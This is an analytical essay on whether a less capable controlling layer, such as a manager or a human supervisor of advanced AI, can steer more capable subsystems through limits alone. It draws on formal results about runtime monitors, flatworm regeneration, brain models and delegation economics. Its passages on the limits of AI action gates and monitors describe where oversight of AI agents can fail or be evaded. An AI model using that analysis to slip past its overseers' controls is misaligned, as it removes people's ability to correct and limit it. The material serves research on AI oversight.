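# Can a Less Capable Controlling Layer Steer More Capable Subsystems by Constraint Alone?

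## What the question asks, and the argument for answering yes

In many systems, the part that sets the limits is less capable than the parts that work within them. A hospital manager without medical training cannot judge whether a surgeon chose the right operation or performed it well, but can still decide which drugs the pharmacy stocks, how much each department may spend and who may operate. Such limits may be enough to get patients well, or they may only prevent certain disasters. People who study government, engineering and biology have all met some form of this problem, as have researchers in artificial intelligence (AI), who expect that people will have to supervise systems that outperform them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists among its topics techniques that may let less capable systems oversee and control more capable ones, and warns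 that the common approaches might not scale to superhuman systems.

The manager in this example is a *controlling layer*, the person, body or component that sets limits on what other parts of a system may do. The surgeons are the *subsystem*, the part that acts within those limits. Theorists of delegation call the two the principal and the agent, and machine-learning researchers call them a weak supervisor and a strong model. The *permitted set* is the set of options the layer leaves open. *Constraint alone* means control only by fixing and enforcing that set, without rewards, persuasion or any change to the subsystem's goals.

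*Prevention* means keeping certain outcomes from happening. *Steering* means bringing about a target outcome, rather than only avoiding unwanted ones. For example, a budget cap can prevent overspending, but it does not repair a patient's hip.

*Understanding* is the ability to tell why an option is good or bad. Checking whether an option is in the permitted set is a different and much easier task. A pharmacy clerk can check a prescription against a list without knowing any pharmacology, and so can a few lines of software. Constraint is appealing largely because checking is so much easier than understanding.

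Someone still has to write the clerk's list, and the rules on who may operate show where the knowledge to write it comes from. In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Condition of participation* for governing bodies requires a hospital's board to appoint the medical staff, but only after considering the existing staff's recommendations. A memorandum from CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, adds that the medical staff must evaluate each practitioner individually and that the board must ensure it does so. For rural emergency hospitals, the Code of Federal Regulations ties surgical and other privileges to recommendations from qualified medical personnel. The board therefore relies on the expertise of colleagues of the people it restricts. Hospitals routinely enforce limits without understanding the work, but setting good limits without anyone's expertise would be much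 harder, and they do not attempt it.

### Four kinds of capability gap

"Less capable" is too broad a term to reason with, because a subsystem can surpass the layer above it in different ways. It may have more *information*, as when the surgeon has seen the scan and the manager hasn't. It may be better at *search* and find a better plan from the same facts. It may have the *speed* to finish before anyone above can react, or the *skill* to carry out a plan that the layer could at best describe. The manager is less skilled than the surgeon and knows less about the patient, but knows more about what the rest of the hospital needs and can afford.

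The line between information and search is the hardest of these to draw. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, counts as knowledge whatever a system can look up under its initial access, without running experiments and without widening its own permissions. Intelligence is then efficiency of search. Give two systems the same knowledge and the same computing budget, and the more intelligent is the one whose ranked proposals pass the test more often. Luuk models this with a number β between 0 and 1. With probability β a system picks the best option available, and otherwise it picks at random from a pool in which a fraction r of the options are productive. Its chance of a productive pick is β + (1 − β)r, so a strong searcher (β₁) outpaces a weak one (β₂) by the factor

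M = [β₁ + (1 − β₁)r] / [β₂ + (1 − β₂)r].

For β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.1, M is about 1.7 when half the options are productive and about 8.3 when one in a hundred is. It cannot exceed β₁/β₂, which is 9. So a gap in search matters most when productive options are rare. The ceiling is less reliable, because it assumes that a weak searcher still finds the best option one time in ten however hard the problem becomes.

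A subsystem can be too fast to supervise without being hard to understand. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, give the example of a car's fuel injection, which runs too fast for a person to supervise as it happens but which engineers understand well enough to limit in advance. By contrast, when a language model writes code for a large program, even the program's developers often do not understand what a change will do, and slowing the model down would not fix that.

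The size of the gap matters as well as its kind. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) argues that legislatures can delegate to central banks because they can monitor the banks, assess their performance and take the power back. Rost calls this a bounded gap. Under a radical gap, the relation could invert, with the agent understanding the principal far better than the principal understands the agent. The principal could then no longer rely on monitoring. This argument is theoretical, since Rost is writing about a hypothetical superintelligent authority. Still, it means that success with central banks is weak evidence about agents much further ahead of their supervisors.

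### Levin's option space

The idea that a higher level might govern by shaping choices comes in its present form from the biologist Michael Levin. His *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022) describes living things as nested problem-solvers, with molecular networks inside cells, cells inside tissues and tissues inside animals. A higher level "deforms the option space" for the levels below it, so that they "do not need to be as clever" and can follow the local gradient, as a ball follows a slope. The whole also benefits from the competence of its parts, because it does not have to manage every detail. The 2024 paper *Collective intelligence* makes the same point by describing an energy landscape that subunits navigate without micromanagement. Levin supports this account with experiments on animals that regrow or rearrange their organs.

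The lower levels in Levin's account, however, know less about the goal than the whole does, and nothing at all about the higher problem space. The question about managers and surgeons, or people and advanced AI, supposes subsystems that are more capable than the layer above them. One of Levin's own examples shows why this difference matters. Someone who wants a healthier metabolism locks the refrigerator at night and puts the keys where their midnight self will be too lazy to find them. The lock works because the midnight self is impatient and thinks only of the next hour. If the midnight self were more patient than the person who hid the keys, and better at working out hiding places, it would soon find them and open the refrigerator.

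In Levin's account, too, the higher level uses more than constraint. He likens his view to earlier work on "upper directedness", in which the larger system directs its components with both constraints and rewards for broad outcomes.

### What constraint leaves out

Levin also ranks ways to influence a system by how much they require knowing about its inner workings. To change what a clock does, one must know its mechanism well enough to rework it. A thermostat needs only a new set temperature. Animals respond to reward and punishment, and people respond to argument. A trainer can teach a pigeon to tell videos of dance from videos of martial arts without knowing anything about its neurons.

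People therefore routinely control things without knowing their inner workings. But the trainer uses rewards, and has to be able to tell dance from martial arts to give them. Limits require less knowledge, because the layer has to recognise only what is out of bounds, not what counts as success. Rewards also create pressures of their own. Simons (1995), in *Control in an Age of Empowerment*, describes how the retailer Nordstrom tracked its salespeople by sales per hour, and some of them claimed that supervisors had pressed them to under-report their hours. Nordstrom paid more than $15 million to settle the claims.

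Writers on AI often group rewards with constraints. According to the EA Forum's entry on capability control, Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) classes both incentives and confinement as ways of restricting what an AI can do, as opposed to ways of shaping its goals. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* also treats rewards for cooperation as a form of control over options, though it discusses them separately from restricting dangerous options. A narrower sense that excludes rewards is better for testing what constraint can do by itself, because a reward works only through the subsystem's preferences, and a layer that relies on rewards needs some information about those preferences.

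Training that alters a system's aims falls outside constraint for a similar reason. In one such method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers adjust a model according to people's ratings of its answers. Manheim and Homewood count this as control because it acts before the model goes into use, but it changes what the model is inclined to do without changing what it is allowed to do.

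Constraint differs from review after the fact in its timing. Manheim and Homewood define *control* as operational measures that act before or during a system's operation to prevent failures. *Oversight* either comes afterwards or belongs to policy and governance, and it serves to detect failures, repair them or discourage future ones. Control requires either limits defined in advance or a person who can judge on the spot what to allow, while oversight requires enough understanding to notice that something went wrong. The drug list is control, whereas a committee that reviews last month's deaths is oversight and needs doctors who can recognize mistakes.

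Constraint seems to suit a layer that lacks understanding, since it requires less understanding at the moment of action. But according to Manheim and Homewood, for limits to suffice without monitoring, designers must formalise all the relevant systems and every scenario in which the limits have to apply. Engineers routinely do this for simple machinery such as fuel injectors. People still monitor medical infusion pumps continuously, even though the pumps have built-in dose ranges and flow rates. Constraint may therefore only shift the need for understanding to the design stage.

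### The argument in three premises

A version of the argument for yes also appears in management. Simons argues that a firm that wants inventive employees should tell them what not to do rather than what to do, because rule books of procedure discourage initiative while prohibitions leave room for it. One large computer company in his article divides its opportunities into green space, where staff may start new ventures, and red space, which senior managers have closed even though the firm could compete there. The senior managers do not have to think of the ventures themselves. Simons does not rely on prohibitions alone, however. He compares them to brakes and pairs them with shared beliefs, measured targets and senior managers' regular involvement in their subordinates' decisions.

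Luuk similarly argues that AI policy should restrict what systems may do and what secrets they can reach, rather than how intelligent they are. In Luuk's simulation of a fast digital setting, a highly intelligent agent completed its discoveries 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one. Mandatory authorisation steps cut that advantage to 2.8 times, because the highly intelligent agent spent little time on fruitless search and so waiting for permission took up a larger share of its total time. But the simulation treats these steps as delays that the agents cannot avoid, so the result assumes that the limits hold.

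Proposals of this kind rest, usually without spelling it out, on three premises:

1. Acceptability: every option in the permitted set is tolerable to the controlling layer.
2. Enforcement: the limits hold against the subsystem.
3. Direction: the subsystem's own efforts within the limits serve the layer's goal.

If all three are true, the layer can expect the result it wants without understanding how the subsystem produces it.

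Let P be the set of permitted options, T the set of tolerable options, G the part of T that achieves the goal, and x the option that the subsystem takes. Acceptability is the claim that every option in P is also in T, and enforcement is the claim that x is in P. Together they guarantee that x is in T whatever the subsystem's aims, which is prevention. Steering means getting x into G, and it also requires direction, the claim that a subsystem working within P tends to choose from G. Acceptability is still needed because direction can fail, and it limits the damage when a well-meant effort misses G.

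The argument's strength is that all three premises can be true of a layer that knows nothing about surgery. But such a layer might not be able to find out whether they are true, and in the hospital any one of them can fail while the other two hold.

Suppose the surgeons are devoted to their patients and prescribe only drugs on the approved list, but the manager approved the list's 300 drugs one at a time. Those drugs form 44,850 pairs, some of which are dangerous, and sooner or later a surgeon will prescribe a dangerous pair in good faith. Acceptability then fails because the manager never assessed the combinations that surgeons choose.

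Now suppose the list is sound in every combination, but one of the same devoted surgeons believes that an unlisted drug would help a patient. The surgeon obtains it under another department's code, and the clerk notices nothing wrong. Even if the drug works, the manager no longer decides what patients receive. The surgeon broke the limit out of devotion to the goal. Simons reports a similar case at the investment bank Salomon Brothers, where a trader trying to increase returns violated the US Treasury's bidding rules and got around the bank's existing controls.

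Lastly, suppose the list is sound and nobody evades it, but the surgeons care most about their own success rates. They accept the easy cases and refer the difficult ones elsewhere. The manager could tolerate every operation they perform, but the patients who most need the hospital go without treatment. Neither a shorter drug list nor a smaller budget would change this. The manager could forbid surgeons to turn patients away, but some refusals are right, and it takes a surgeon's judgement to distinguish them from those that only protect a success rate.

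## Preventing bad outcomes and bringing about good ones

Surgeons who refer difficult cases elsewhere still operate on some patients, but a firm that controls its couriers only by prohibition could end up with no deliveries at all. Suppose it forbids speeding, private errands and leaving parcels with strangers. A courier who never leaves the depot obeys all three rules but delivers nothing. Acceptability and enforcement both hold, because nothing intolerable has happened and nobody has broken a limit, but no rule requires anyone to drive. Officials who work to rule exploit the same gap.

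A program that never does anything wrong may do nothing at all. Computer scientists therefore separate requirements to prevent bad outcomes from requirements to bring about good ones, which lets them prove what prohibition can and cannot achieve.

### Safety and liveness

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat each run of a program as an infinite sequence of states. If the program finishes, its last state repeats forever. A *property* is a set of such runs. A *safety property* forbids some "bad thing", and any run that breaks it has a finite opening stretch after which no continuation can satisfy the property. For example, a courier who leaves a parcel with a stranger has broken a rule against doing so, whatever happens afterwards. The "bad thing" need not be dangerous. The rule that a shop serves customers in order of arrival is also a safety property.

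A *liveness property* requires some "good thing" to happen eventually. Formally, P is a liveness property if every finite sequence α has at least one continuation β such that the whole run αβ lies in P. "The parcel eventually arrives" is an example. A courier who has sat in the depot for three weeks has not violated it, because they could still set off tomorrow, so an observer can never be certain that it has been violated.

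In *Session 9 Liveness*, Leslie Lamport, the computer scientist who introduced the distinction, gives a programming example similar to the idle courier. Programs that share a resource often have to obey mutual exclusion, which means that no two of them may be in their "critical section", the code that uses the resource, at the same time. Lamport points out that an algorithm trivially satisfies this requirement if no program ever enters its critical section.

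Most practical requirements combine safety and liveness, and Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "Stay on public roads until the parcel arrives, and make sure that it does" splits into a ban on leaving the road early and a demand for eventual arrival. Alpern and Schneider also show that combining safety properties yields only more safety properties, and that the only property of both kinds is the one that every possible run satisfies. Therefore, no list of prohibitions is equivalent to "the parcel eventually arrives". A list can at best impose a stricter requirement, such as a deadline.

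### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) shows that a monitor can enforce only safety properties if all it can do is watch a program's steps and halt the program when it is about to break a rule. Firewalls and most operating-system access controls work this way. Such a monitor observes only the current run, so it must judge each run independently of others. It cannot observe future steps, so it cannot allow an unacceptable sequence of steps on the chance that later ones will make the run acceptable, because the program might stop before then. And if it rejects a run, it must do so after finitely many steps. Any policy that meets these three conditions is a safety property.

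In one of Schneider's examples, from electronic commerce, a monitor can prevent a seller who has taken a customer's money from doing anything except providing the service. It cannot guarantee that the seller provides the service, because the seller may stop acting altogether.

Adding a deadline to a goal does not enable a halting monitor to achieve it. "Deliver by five o'clock" is a safety property, since at one minute past five anyone can see that the courier has broken it. But Schneider's result does not imply that a monitor can enforce every safety property. He concludes that no halting monitor can enforce a rule that nobody may go without a resource for more than a set number of seconds, because it can stop the program but not the clock. Similarly, halting the courier at 4.59 does not deliver the parcel. If the rule counts the program's own steps instead of seconds, a monitor can enforce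 it by halting the program in time, but the halted program still does not hand over the resource.

The prospect of being halted can also motivate people. A courier who expects to lose a day's wages if the firm halts them may deliver the parcel to avoid the loss. The courier is then responding to the threat of a penalty, and penalties, like rewards, fall outside constraint alone.

Monitors can do more than halt a program. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) studied monitors that suppress a program's actions and insert others. Such a monitor can hold back a series of actions, let the program continue as if they had taken effect, and release them once the series as a whole is acceptable. Databases handle bank transfers similarly, changing both accounts or neither. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* proves that these monitors can enforce every safety property that a computer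 can check and that allows a program to do nothing. They can also enforce some liveness properties, such as the requirement that any program that acts must eventually perform an audit.

The monitor enforces the audit policy by holding back everything until the audit comes. If the audit never comes, the monitor releases nothing, and the empty record counts as compliance even though nobody has audited anything. A faithful monitor cannot insert the audit itself, because it must leave acceptable runs unchanged and the program might have been about to perform the audit. A controlling layer that is allowed to change acceptable runs can do the audit, but it is then doing the work rather than limiting it, and it needs the skill to audit.

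Ligatti and colleagues show that even these monitors cannot ensure that a program terminates or, when there are two or more resources, that it eventually releases every resource it has taken. Their model also assumes that a monitor can hold actions back, which is often untrue. For example, a monitor cannot hold back an email until it has seen the reply. It may also be unable to insert an action that requires a secret key. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) makes explicit that a monitor cannot enforce a ban on an action it cannot suppress.

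AI agents that send messages and move money face the same difficulty, because many of their actions are irreversible. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) analyses a gate that checks each action before it takes effect, using the example of an assistant that handles a user's email and payments. The gate can enforce a daily cap on transfers to each recipient, or a rule that the assistant sends nothing after the user revokes its access. It cannot enforce a rule that a confirmation eventually follows every payment. The gate cannot reverse a payment that has gone through, and if it blocks the payment, it also blocks an assistant that would have sent the confirmation. More generally, Ray proves that such a gate enforces exactly those policies that are safety properties and whose acceptable histories it can recognise, given correct answers to the queries it makes about each action. *Toward Safe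 LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to constrain agents built on language models, rates monitors of this general kind highly for practicality and demonstrated benefit, but notes that their guarantees cover only one step or a short sequence of steps.

These theorems concern what a monitor guarantees by itself, whatever the program does. Limits can still help a program succeed. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) tested language-model agents on a benchmark that lets forbidden actions go through and scores only the final state of the records. A gate that blocked these actions in advance raised the agents' success rate, because a wrong action could silently corrupt the records and leave the task beyond recovery. The agents were already trying to complete the task before the gate was added, so it only had to prevent these mistakes.

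### Ruling out everything except the goal

Prohibition can steer a courier if the firm forbids every destination except the right one, because any delivery the courier then makes will be correct. But the firm needs knowledge to write such a rule, and a simple count shows how much.

Suppose the courier's round has 1,024 doors, only one of which is right. Identifying it takes 10 bits of information, because each yes-or-no answer can halve the list and 2¹⁰ = 1,024. In general, cutting N options to n supplies log₂(N/n) bits. A firm that closes three of four equal districts cuts 1,024 doors to 256 and supplies 2 bits of direction. A firm that closes every door but the right one supplies all 10, and it can do that reliably only if it already has those 10 bits, for instance because it knows the address.

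A courier who picks doors at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding the right one without the 2-bit rule and a 1 in 256 chance with it. The courier has to supply the other 8 bits. A courier who can read the label on the parcel can supply them, but would also have found the door without the firm's help. If the courier knows the right door half the time and otherwise guesses, the rule raises the chance of success only from about 50.05 to 50.2 per cent.

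The firm's 2 bits also have to be correct. If it chooses the open district blindly, the right door is in that district one time in four. The guessing courier's chance is then ¼ × 1/256, or 1/1,024, the same as without the rule. For the courier who can read the label, the blind rule lowers the chance of delivery from certainty to one in four. A layer that cuts options without information about where the goal lies shrinks the permitted set but does not steer, and the more capable the subsystem is, the more harm such a cut can do.

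This count gives all doors equal probability and doesn't measure how bad the wrong ones are. If the three closed districts are full of landmines, the 2-bit rule is worth having because it prevents harm, even though it does little to get the parcel delivered.

A firm can also have the 10 bits without knowing the answer, if it has a test. For example, it could accept only the one key in 1,024 that opens a particular lock. Whoever wrote that rule may never have seen the right key, because the lock excludes the other 1,023, but somebody still had to know that the lock was on the right door. Such tests greatly help a layer that knows less than its subsystem, since recognising an answer is often easier than finding one. But a test only rejects wrong answers, so it doesn't make the courier try any of the keys.

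### Resetting a target in flatworms

In a courier firm, the missing direction comes from people who can read labels and want to be paid. Its source is less obvious in living tissue. Some of the best evidence comes from planarians, small flatworms that regrow a whole body from a fragment. A piece cut from the middle normally grows a head at the front and a tail at the back. Its cells maintain voltage differences across their membranes and exchange signals through small channels called gap junctions.

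Durant, Morokuma and colleagues (2017), in *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients*, briefly disturbed this electrical signalling in trunk fragments. Some fragments grew a head at each end and others grew normally, in a constant ratio. The Allen Institute puts the two-headed share at 25 per cent. The review *Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration* describes worms that grew two heads after researchers temporarily blocked their gap junctions. When the researchers cut these worms again in plain water, long after the blocking drug had left the tissue, they regrew two heads, and so did later generations.

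The direction of the voltage change also matters. According to the same review, a treatment that reduces the voltage across cell membranes produces two-headed worms, while one that increases it produces headless ones. The Scientist's *Image of the Day* reports a 2019 study in which the Tufts University team made a two-headed worm by altering the voltage pattern at the wound. A Tufts dissertation, *The Biophysical Regulation of Target Morphology in the Planarian Flatworm*, adds that the early electrical signals help set up the head-to-tail axis before the first known difference in gene activity between the two ends. This timing makes it less likely that the voltages are just a by-product of earlier differences in gene activity.

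Much of this work comes from Michael Levin's laboratory at Tufts, but the basic effect is older. *The Flatworm Macrostomum lignano Is a Powerful Model Organism* credits Marsh and Beams with using electricity to set the head-to-tail axis of planarian fragments in the 1940s and 1950s.

The experimenters could not have specified, cell by cell, how to build a head with its brain and eyes, but they did not need to, because the tissue builds heads by itself. Like the thermostat in Levin's ranking, the tissue needs only a new setpoint, the stored value it works towards. The experimenters could therefore steer tissue that was more competent at building heads than they were, without fully understanding how it does so.

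Using a gap-junction blocker may count as constraint, since it restricts cells by cutting off signals between them. A temporary scratch through the sheet of cells in an early embryo is an even purer restriction. *Collective intelligence* describes how such a scratch can divide the sheet into islands that each build an embryo, producing twins or triplets. An experimenter can therefore produce twins with only a barrier, provided they know what isolated islands of cells do.

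In the flatworms, however, the restriction has ended by the time of the second cut, so it can no longer be limiting what the tissue does. If worms keep regrowing two heads in plain water, the treatment must have changed something inside the tissue that alters the body towards which it regrows. One of the drugs that produced two heads also works by opening channels in the cell membrane, which is hard to describe as a prohibition. Some biologists may prefer to call the result a lasting change in the tissue's polarity rather than a stored target. Under either description, the experimenters changed the subsystem itself, so these experiments don't show steering by constraint alone, for the same reason that training an AI model doesn't.

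The researchers also had rather coarse control. Choosing between no head, one head and two heads takes at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits, and only about a quarter of treated fragments took the new form in the 2017 work. *Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies* describes another flatworm whose head grew back in the shape of one of three other species' heads after its gap junctions were briefly blocked, although its genome was unchanged. The researchers could push the tissue away from its usual result, but chance determined which shape appeared.

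### A simple part that trains a capable one

The brain may contain a controlling layer that is simpler than what it controls. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, sets out such a model in his 2022 series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*. He divides the brain into a *learning subsystem*, which includes the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, and a *steering subsystem*, which consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. In his account, the learning subsystem makes up about 96 per cent of the human brain by volume and starts life with general learning machinery but almost no useful content. It later acquires everything a person knows about subjects such as chess or mortgages. The steering subsystem does not represent such subjects, but has inborn circuits for functions such as hunger, pain and some social responses.

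Byrnes explains how the simpler steering subsystem could still guide a person toward things that its few inborn circuits cannot represent, such as a bakery. The learning subsystem produces a thought, such as a plan to visit the bakery. Learned predictors translate the thought into the few terms that the steering subsystem can use, for example that a sweet taste is likely. The steering subsystem combines these predictions with what it detects in the body, such as a lack of food, and sends a signal that makes the thought more or less likely to continue. When the person eats a cake, the predictors adjust to match the actual taste.

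If the model is right, it is strong evidence that a less capable layer can steer a more capable one. It is not evidence that constraint alone is enough, because the steering subsystem works by reward and shapes the goals that the learning subsystem develops. The steering subsystem is simple but has some useful information. It can recognise sweetness and pain, and the signals it rewards were shaped by natural selection over a much longer period than people have had to work out how to supervise advanced AI.

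Neuroscientists also disagree about how much of the cortex's organisation is inborn. If evolution built a lot of content into the cortex, the steering subsystem does less than Byrnes supposes, and its success shows less about what simple controllers can achieve.

A second objection is that reward steers towards whatever the simpler part can detect. Saccharin tastes sweet but provides no energy, so it triggers the taste circuit without meeting the need that made sweetness worth rewarding. Some people also take appetite-reducing drugs that act partly on the hypothalamus and brainstem. In the model's terms, their learning subsystem has produced a plan that alters the part that steers it.

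The brain's arrangement also has advantages that a human supervisor may lack. The learning subsystem cannot leave the skull or switch to another source of reward, and its training starts in infancy, before it is capable of much. A supervisor who takes over an already capable system has none of these advantages.

In a 2012 paper on what he calls *upper-directed systems*, the biologist Daniel McShea describes a form of direction that does not depend on training. He argues that goal-directed things are typically small entities moving within a larger field that guides them, such as a bacterium in a gradient of food. The bacterium returns to its course after a disturbance, which McShea calls persistence, and it can reach the food from many starting points, which he calls plasticity. The field is larger than the bacterium but no more intelligent, so upper direction does not require an intelligent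 controller.

A gradient, however, does not restrict where the bacterium can swim. The bacterium heads for the food because its own machinery responds to differences in concentration. Somebody who wanted to move bacteria to a particular spot would have to know the spot, put food there, and have bacteria that eat that food. A more capable animal might learn that food in a certain place means a trap, and stay away.

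Mazes come closer to steering by constraint. In *Are Biological Systems More Intelligent Than Artificial Intelligence?*, Bennett (2024) cites a slime mould that normally spreads in all directions but finds the shortest path when researchers place it in a maze. The walls only block movement and don't mark the shortest path. But the researchers had also put food at two points in the maze, and the slime mould withdrew from the dead ends and kept the connection between the food sources. Without food, there would have been no particular path to find. The slime mould meets the direction premise because its own feeding habits happen to solve the researchers' problem.

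### Limits that are too tight

When direction has to come from the subsystem, the limits must leave it room to act. Bennett offers a theorem about how much room, which he calls the Law of the Stack. He models a system as a stack of layers in which the behaviour of each layer determines what the one above can do, as cells determine what an organ can do. A *policy* is the constraint that a layer embodies, and its *weakness*, written |Ext(π)|, is the number of ways of adding further commitments without contradicting it, including adding none. A weak policy is thus one that leaves many options open. For the task at the next layer up, let |O| be the number of correct outputs, and let the utility ε be the weakness of the weakest correct policy minus |O|. Bennett uses ε as a measure of adaptability. The law is

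ε + |O| ≤ 2^|Ext(π)|,

where π is the policy of the lower layer.

The proof is by counting. The upper layer's vocabulary contains at most one term for each option that the lower layer leaves open, and n terms can form at most 2ⁿ combinations. The left-hand side can therefore be at most 1,024 if the lower layer leaves ten options open, and at most 8 if stricter limits reduce those options to three. Stricter limits on the parts thus reduce the maximum adaptability of the whole system, however capable the upper layer is. Bennett connects this with the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, under which a regulator needs at least as much variety as the disturbances it has to absorb.

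The theorem assumes that the vocabularies are finite, that the upper layer gets its whole vocabulary from what the lower policy leaves open, and that at least one correct policy exists at the upper layer. The last two assumptions can easily fail in an organisation. A courier firm's manager is not made of couriers and has other sources of information, so the law fits the firm as a whole better than it fits the manager.

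Even where the assumptions hold, the law gives only an upper limit on adaptability. Slack in the lower layer is necessary for adaptability above a certain level, but it does not produce adaptability. For example, couriers with complete freedom might all stay in the depot. The limit is also very loose for large systems. A lower layer with 100 open options allows an adaptability value of about 10³⁰, which a real system might never approach, so tightening the constraints on that layer somewhat could make no practical difference. Because the model measures adaptability by counting options, a system may also score highly for having many ways to do something nobody needs. Bennett describes his examples from computing, drone swarms and military command as aids to intuition rather than empirical proof.

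Another of his results is that a collective can act as one only if there is a policy that all its parts can follow. Suppose three couriers need to meet at a depot to exchange parcels, but separate rules admit the first only before ten, the second only between nine and noon, and the third only after eleven. Each rule may be sensible by itself, and the second courier can meet either of the others, but the three can never all meet.

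Bennett calls such a remaining group a splinter and compares the process with cancer, in which cells cut off from the body's signals grow independently. He presents this as a formal analogy rather than a claim about biology. The result follows almost immediately from the definitions, since sets with no common member cannot supply a common policy. In practice, it is useful as a warning that individually harmless prohibitions can together make the goal impossible.

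Bennett advises using the weakest limits that still produce the desired behaviour. For systems such as lab-grown brain tissue connected to a computer, he suggests choosing some conditions, observing what the system does, tightening or relaxing the conditions, and repeating. This can work for a designer who does not understand the parts, because each observation provides some of the information missing from the first set of limits. But the designer must be able to tell whether each result is closer to the goal than the last, and must survive the early mistakes. A courier firm can do both, because it can count the parcels that arrive and can survive losing a few while it adjusts its rules.

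## Limiting the choices of a better-informed expert

A hospital manager often has nothing as easy to count as delivered parcels. Suppose the head of surgery spends $700,000 on equipment in a year. The manager can see that figure in the accounts but cannot tell whether the department needed that much or only $600,000. The head of surgery can tell, but wants somewhat more equipment than the hospital needs.

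In what economists call the delegation problem, a principal knows less than an agent, the two want slightly different things, and the principal cannot pay the agent for deciding well. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal Delegation*, explain that the principal's task is then to fix a set of decisions and let the agent pick from it. The principal therefore steers by constraint alone, and the agent's advantage in capability is better information. Bengt Holmström analysed the problem in 1977 and 1984, Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano extended his results in 1991, and political scientists have since applied the model to legislatures and their agencies.

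The theory assumes perfect enforcement, so the agent always stays within the permitted set. It represents how far the agent's aims differ from the principal's as a number, which makes it possible to calculate how much of a good result comes from the limit and how much from shared aims.

### The best spending cap

Let θ be the department's need in millions of dollars, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Only the surgeon observes θ. The manager wants spending y to equal θ, and loses (y − θ)² when it doesn't. The surgeon wants y to equal θ + b, and loses (y − θ − b)² when it doesn't. The surgeon's *bias*, b, is positive here.

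If the manager sets no limit, the surgeon always spends b too much, and the manager loses b². If the manager instead fixes one budget for every year, the best budget is ½, and the expected loss is the variance of θ, 1/12 (about 0.0833).

A cap c lies between these extremes. The surgeon spends θ + b when that is below c, and otherwise spends c. The manager therefore loses b² when the need is below c − b, and (c − θ)² when it is above. The expected loss is

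L(c) = b²(c − b) + [(1 − c)³ + b³]/3.

The slope of the loss with respect to the cap c is b² − (1 − c)², which is zero when c = 1 − b. With this cap, the loss is b² − (4/3)b³.

The right cap is 1 − b because it equals the manager's best guess about the need, given only that the surgeon would like to spend at least that much. With this cap, the surgeon hits the limit whenever the need exceeds 1 − 2b. The average need in those cases is halfway between 1 − 2b and 1, which is 1 − b.

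When b is more than ½, a cap of 1 − b would bind even in a year with no need, so it would amount to a fixed budget of 1 − b. A fixed budget of ½ is better. The table compares the manager's expected losses.

| Bias b | Full discretion | Best cap | One fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0100 | 0.0087 | 0.0833 |
| 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.0417 | 0.0833 |
| 0.4 | 0.1600 | 0.0747 | 0.0833 |
| 0.5 | 0.2500 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |

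The cap reduces the loss even though the manager never learns the need, but it adds little when the surgeon's bias is small. At b = 0.1, moving from a fixed budget to full discretion cuts the loss by 0.0733, and the cap cuts it by a further 0.0013. About 98 per cent of the improvement comes from letting a surgeon with nearly the same aims use what they know. At b = 0.25, discretion and the cap contribute equally. At b = 0.4, full discretion does worse than a fixed budget, but capped discretion does slightly better. At b = 0.5, even capped discretion is no better than a fixed budget.

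More elaborate limits do not help in this case. Suppose the manager also forbids amounts between $400,000 and $600,000. A surgeon who wanted $450,000 drops to $400,000, but one who wanted $550,000 goes up to $600,000. These changes cancel on average, so the gap makes spending less accurate without offsetting the bias. The manager could also discourage exaggeration by answering large requests with a random amount. *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues, 2009) proves that no such lottery beats the simple cap, because the added randomness harms the manager more than it helps.

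The cap also remains optimal under many changes to the model. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2024) traces how later economists relaxed Holmström's assumptions about how likely each state is and what form the losses take, and found conditions under which an unbroken range of permitted decisions is still best. In an important exception that goes back to Melumad and Shibano, the principal should permit only two decisions if the agent's bias changes steeply with the state.

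### What the manager still has to know

The formula 1 − b depends on the highest possible need and the size of the bias. An error in estimating either one can make a cap worse than no cap.

If a surgeon's bias is 0.1 but the manager believes it is 0.25, the manager sets the cap at 0.75 instead of 0.9, and the expected loss is 0.0120, compared with 0.0100 under full discretion. An error about the range of needs increases the loss much more. If needs actually run from 0 to 2 million dollars, a cap of $900,000 raises the expected loss from 0.01 to about 0.23, because it leaves the department short in more than half of all years. The manager must also know the direction of the bias. A surgeon who always wants to spend $250,000 too little would never exceed a cap of $750,000, so the manager would need to set a minimum instead.

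*Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* considers a principal who is unsure of the agent's preferences. It finds that a single cap for all agents is still best if the principal's utility is concave enough, which roughly means that large errors are bad enough compared with small ones. Otherwise, the principal may gain by offering different terms of discretion and letting each agent choose among them. The principal then needs less information about each agent, but still has to know which biases are likely.

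The cap also works only if the manager observes what the surgeon spends and commits in advance not to use what the request reveals. If the surgeon asks for $600,000 and the bias is $100,000, the manager can work out that the need is $500,000 and will be tempted to cut the request. A surgeon who expects the cut will ask for more, and the manager can no longer infer the need from the request. Goltsman and colleagues calculate that if the manager merely listens to advice and then decides freely, the expected loss is at least b(1 − b)/3, even if an honest mediator carries the messages. For b = 0.1 that is 0.03, three times the loss from giving the surgeon full discretion.

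Few managers can commit fully to the limits they set. Alonso and Matouschek (2007), in *Relational delegation*, allow for any degree of commitment and find that when the agent's bias is small, the best arrangement is still to let the agent make any decision below a threshold.

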